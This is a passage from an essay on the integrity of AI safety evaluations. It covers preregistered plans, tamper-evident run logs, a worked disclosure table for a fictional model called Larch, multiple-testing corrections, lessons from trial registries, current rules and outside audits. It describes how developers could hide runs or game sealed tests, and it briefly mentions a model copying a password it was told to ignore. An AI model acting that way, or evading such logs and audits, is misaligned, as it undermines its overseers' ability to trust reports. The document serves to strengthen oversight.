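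The plan takes a few hours to write, and its usual weakness is vagueness. A plan that says only "We will test for malware assistance" lets the developer choose the grader, prompts and metric after seeing the scores. Government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed the network's *Best Practice* guide in July 2026. The guide calls preregistration best practice. Under the guide, evaluators also write and approve draft reports of the results before they start work on the model. If a draft table has an empty cell for a result, they can't easily drop that result later without explaining why.

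As a rule of thumb, the guide also recommends splitting a benchmark into two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score, though it notes that the number of items matters more than the percentages. The split prevents tuning from inflating the score, but it can leave too few items for a safety claim. If the final set is a quarter of 500 prompts, even zero failures in those 125 would only rule out hazard rates above about 2.4%.

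### During testing: an append-only log

An append-only log is a file that lets the developer add entries but not change old ones. Each run's entry should identify the snapshot, prompt set, settings, grader, code version and purpose (debugging, selection, confirmation or exploration). The network's guide recommends recording most of this, along with full transcripts and the settings that the evaluators tried and discarded.

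The system should log each run when it starts, before anyone can see a score. Otherwise a team can cancel a run that is going badly and leave no record of it. If every start is logged, an abandoned run appears as a start without a finish, and the developer has to give a reason.

To make later changes detectable, each log entry can include a hash of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If someone alters an old entry, its hash will no longer match the one recorded in the next entry. The developer could still hide the change by recalculating all the later hashes, so it should send the latest hash to an outside body every day.

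Storage costs little compared with running the model, although transcripts of dangerous tests need tight security. Unlogged tests are a harder problem, because hashes protect only what is in the log. If an engineer loads a snapshot on another machine and tests it there, the hash chain stays intact and doesn't show that a test is missing. Building logging into the software that loads the model makes such omissions more difficult.

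### After testing: the disclosure

The disclosure for Larch fits in one table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Larch complies with fewer than 2% of English-language requests to write malware |
| Plan | Lodged with an outside body before the first test; no amendments |
| Variants tried | 24 snapshots, with one system prompt and no tools |
| Runs started | 57: 24 for selection, 1 for confirmation, 30 exploratory, and 2 that a server fault interrupted and the developer repeated |
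| Selection rule | Fewest failures on 500 prompts; the later snapshot wins a tie |
| Failures on those prompts, in training order | 23, 19, 17, 14, 16, 12, 15, 13, 11, 12, 10, 13, 9, 10, 12, 8, 11, 7, 9, 10, 4, 8, 6, 7 |
| Released snapshot | Number 21 |
| Result on new prompts | 26 failures in 2,000 (1.3%; 95% interval 0.9% to 1.9%); pass mark 29 |
| Exploratory finding | Snapshot 21 tried in 30 other languages, 60 prompts each; most failures in Welsh, 4 of 60; retest under way |

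An outsider can recompute much of the analysis from this record. On its own, snapshot 21's result of 4 failures in 500 would have looked impressive, with a p-value of 2.8% under the null hypothesis that the hazard rate is 2% or more. Bonferroni's correction for 24 snapshots raises the p-value to 67%.

The order of the scores also shows that the training probably helped. The first six snapshots average 16.8 failures and the last six average 7.3, a much larger drop than chance would explain. The later average is a failure rate of 1.5%, which is a better guide to snapshot 21's true rate than its own winning score of 0.8% and is close to the 1.3% measured on new prompts.

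The p-value for the confirmation run is 1.2%, so the result would still be significant if the developer had secretly run four confirmation tests and published the best, but not if it had run five.

Disclosing all this lets competitors learn how many snapshots the developer trained and how fast they improved, and journalists may quote the 23 failures of a snapshot that nobody will ever use. The table can also mislead if the developer defines a variant narrowly. If it had tried five system prompts on each of the 24 snapshots but counted only snapshots, it would have reported 24 variants instead of 120. Outsiders also can't tell from the table whether the "new" prompts influenced training.

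### Surprises that were not in the plan

The Welsh result shows how to report a finding the plan didn't anticipate. If the true hazard rate were 1.3% in every language, any one language would have a 0.8% chance of 4 or more failures in 60. The chance of this happening in at least one of 30 languages is about 21%. Welsh is worth testing further, but this result doesn't establish a weakness, and readers can see that only because the disclosure gives the number of languages. Several hundred new Welsh prompts would probably settle whether the weakness is real.

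A developer that accepted only the findings its plan covered would do more harm than one with no plan, because many dangerous behaviours are ones nobody thought to test for. If a tester finds that a model has copied a password it was told to ignore, the transcript is evidence that this can happen, even if no threshold was chosen in advance. The developer should respond to an unplanned sign of danger with more testing or an immediate safeguard. It should also run a new test before anyone relies on an unplanned sign of safety, since it could have searched through many results to find one.

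### What trial registries achieved

Medicine has the longest experience with this kind of record. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial and its main outcome before enrolling patients. The aim was to stop outcome switching, in which researchers quietly replace a disappointing outcome with a more favorable one.

Registration may have made a large difference. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by one US institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance, 2 (8%) reported one. Other things changed over the same decades, such as the quality of existing treatments, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

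Trial registration did not end outcome switching. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) looked at 323 published trials and found that only 147 had been adequately registered. In 46 of those 147 (31%), the published main outcome differed from the registered one. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals. They found discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter in 58 of them, and an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters. Registries let anyone detect switching by comparing the documents, but few people made the comparison.

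In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. Similarly, an outside body could approve an AI developer's test plan and commit to publishing the results whatever they are.

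The comparison with medicine is weaker when models change every week. A trial tests one treatment for years, whereas a plan for one snapshot may be out of date before it is approved. The developer can register the procedure once and test each new snapshot under the same rules, as Larch's plan does. If a test becomes too easy, the developer can log an amendment before seeing any results from the new version of the test, and run both versions on the same snapshot so that readers can relate the old scores to the new ones.

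Speed also makes cheating easier. A developer could run an automated test on Monday, register the plan on Tuesday and repeat the test on Wednesday, whereas nobody can secretly complete a five-year trial before registering it. But new prompts cost far less than new patients, so a developer can afford a confirmation run on prompts they have never seen. That run gives protection even if the plan was registered late, and most drug trials can't afford an equivalent.

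### What current rules ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the checklist that Reed and colleagues used in their audit. The checklist has 28 criteria and is the most detailed of the current reporting standards. For full credit, a developer must state whether it fixed its score thresholds before or after the test, what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. The developer can give sensitive details to an independent body that vouches for them. The standard is voluntary and covers only the quality of reporting, so a poor test can score well if the report describes it fully.

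The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies to the most capable models. Developers can follow it or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Appendix 3 of the chapter requires internal validity (results are accurate within the test), external validity (they apply outside it) and reproducibility (others can repeat them).

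California's frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

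| Rule | Variants tested | Elicitation | Uncertainty | Omitted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Name the versions tested and say whether any is the released one | Methods, prompts, tools and resource limits | An interval or standard error, and the number of runs behind each reported figure | Results under major alternative conditions, or a statement that the developer tested none |
| Network guide | Record the model version for every run | Record each change, the reason and its effect | Standard errors or intervals | Keep records of discarded settings |
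| EU Code | Compare scores across versions | Match the skill of likely misusers, and describe the methods | Significance and power, as examples of ways to show validity | Give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific beyond the ban on misleading statements |

None of these four requires a developer to publish the total number of variants or attempts, or to correct for multiple tests. STREAM's criterion on the number of runs comes close, but it covers only the runs behind the reported figures. Larch's developer could meet it by reporting one run of 2,000 prompts without mentioning the other 23 snapshots. The network's guide recommends that evaluators record discarded settings, but it is written for outside evaluators running automated capability tests. It doesn't cover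 the interpretation of results, where a correction would belong, or tests of how often a model misbehaves.

The EU Code has the strongest rule on omission, but its scope is debatable. The Code's definition of a model includes the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few safeguards, and widely used versions, so a developer could argue that it excludes a discarded snapshot. The lighter tests that developers run at intervals during training also don't have to meet Appendix 3's standards. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their full evaluations, with results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and supply them to the AI Office on request. The public may see only a summary.

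The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These show a regulator what the test looks like, but five samples from a test with a 2% failure rate have only about a 10% chance of including a failure. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The Code also rightly requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

US guidance is still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The international network's guide still cited it in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary, so the draft can't require anyone to report attempts or correct for them. In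 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on another draft about measuring how much these systems improve what people can do.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes cards that record the circumstances of a test. They cover six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. Integrity includes who chose and paid the auditors, which 17 of the 20 reports examined in the paper did not mention. When describing the method, a card could easily include the number of variants tried, although this is not one of the six features.

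The missing requirement would take little effort to add. A rule could require the developer to report how many variants it might have released, how many runs it started for each claim, and its selection rule. It need not prescribe a correction method such as Bonferroni's, because a reader who has the counts can apply whichever correction suits the decision.

### Checks by outsiders

Larch's readers still have to trust the developer that there were 24 snapshots and that the 2,000 prompts were new. A sealed test set, whose prompts an outside evaluator writes and holds, can remove the second doubt. The developer freezes the snapshot, the evaluator runs the test, and the developer receives a score but not the prompts.

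NIST started a programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. It grades models on data reserved for the programme (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*) and will begin with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). A developer could still submit ten snapshots and publicise the best, so the evaluator has to limit submissions or publish every score.

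Sealed test questions can also leak during the test, because the developer can record any prompts the evaluator sends to a model on the developer's servers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* forbids companies that follow it from storing or analysing outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Running the model on hardware that the evaluator controls would be stronger protection, but it would create a risk that someone steals the weights. Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from pointing out ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key, so the evaluator should publish a few sample items and let a second expert group inspect the rest.

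New prompts take a lot of expert time. If an expert needs ten minutes to write and check each one, 2,000 prompts take about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. Reusing them would spread that work over more tests, but only within the limits described earlier for the Ladder.

To check the number of snapshots, an auditor needs access to the log and an independent source, such as the records of jobs run on the developer's computers. The auditor takes a random sample of the jobs that loaded a snapshot and looks for each one in the log. If 5% of those jobs are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing job.

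Sampling is much less likely to catch a single deliberate omission. If the developer left out one failed confirmation run among 1,000 jobs, a sample of 59 would find it only 6% of the time. It would be better for the auditor to compare all 1,000 automatically and then read the few that don't match. This requires deep access to the company's systems, and developers already cite the risk to trade secrets. It also takes time. The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and a developer could produce several new snapshots in that period. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may be reluctant to report a mismatch, so a regulator or a common fund should choose and pay the auditor.
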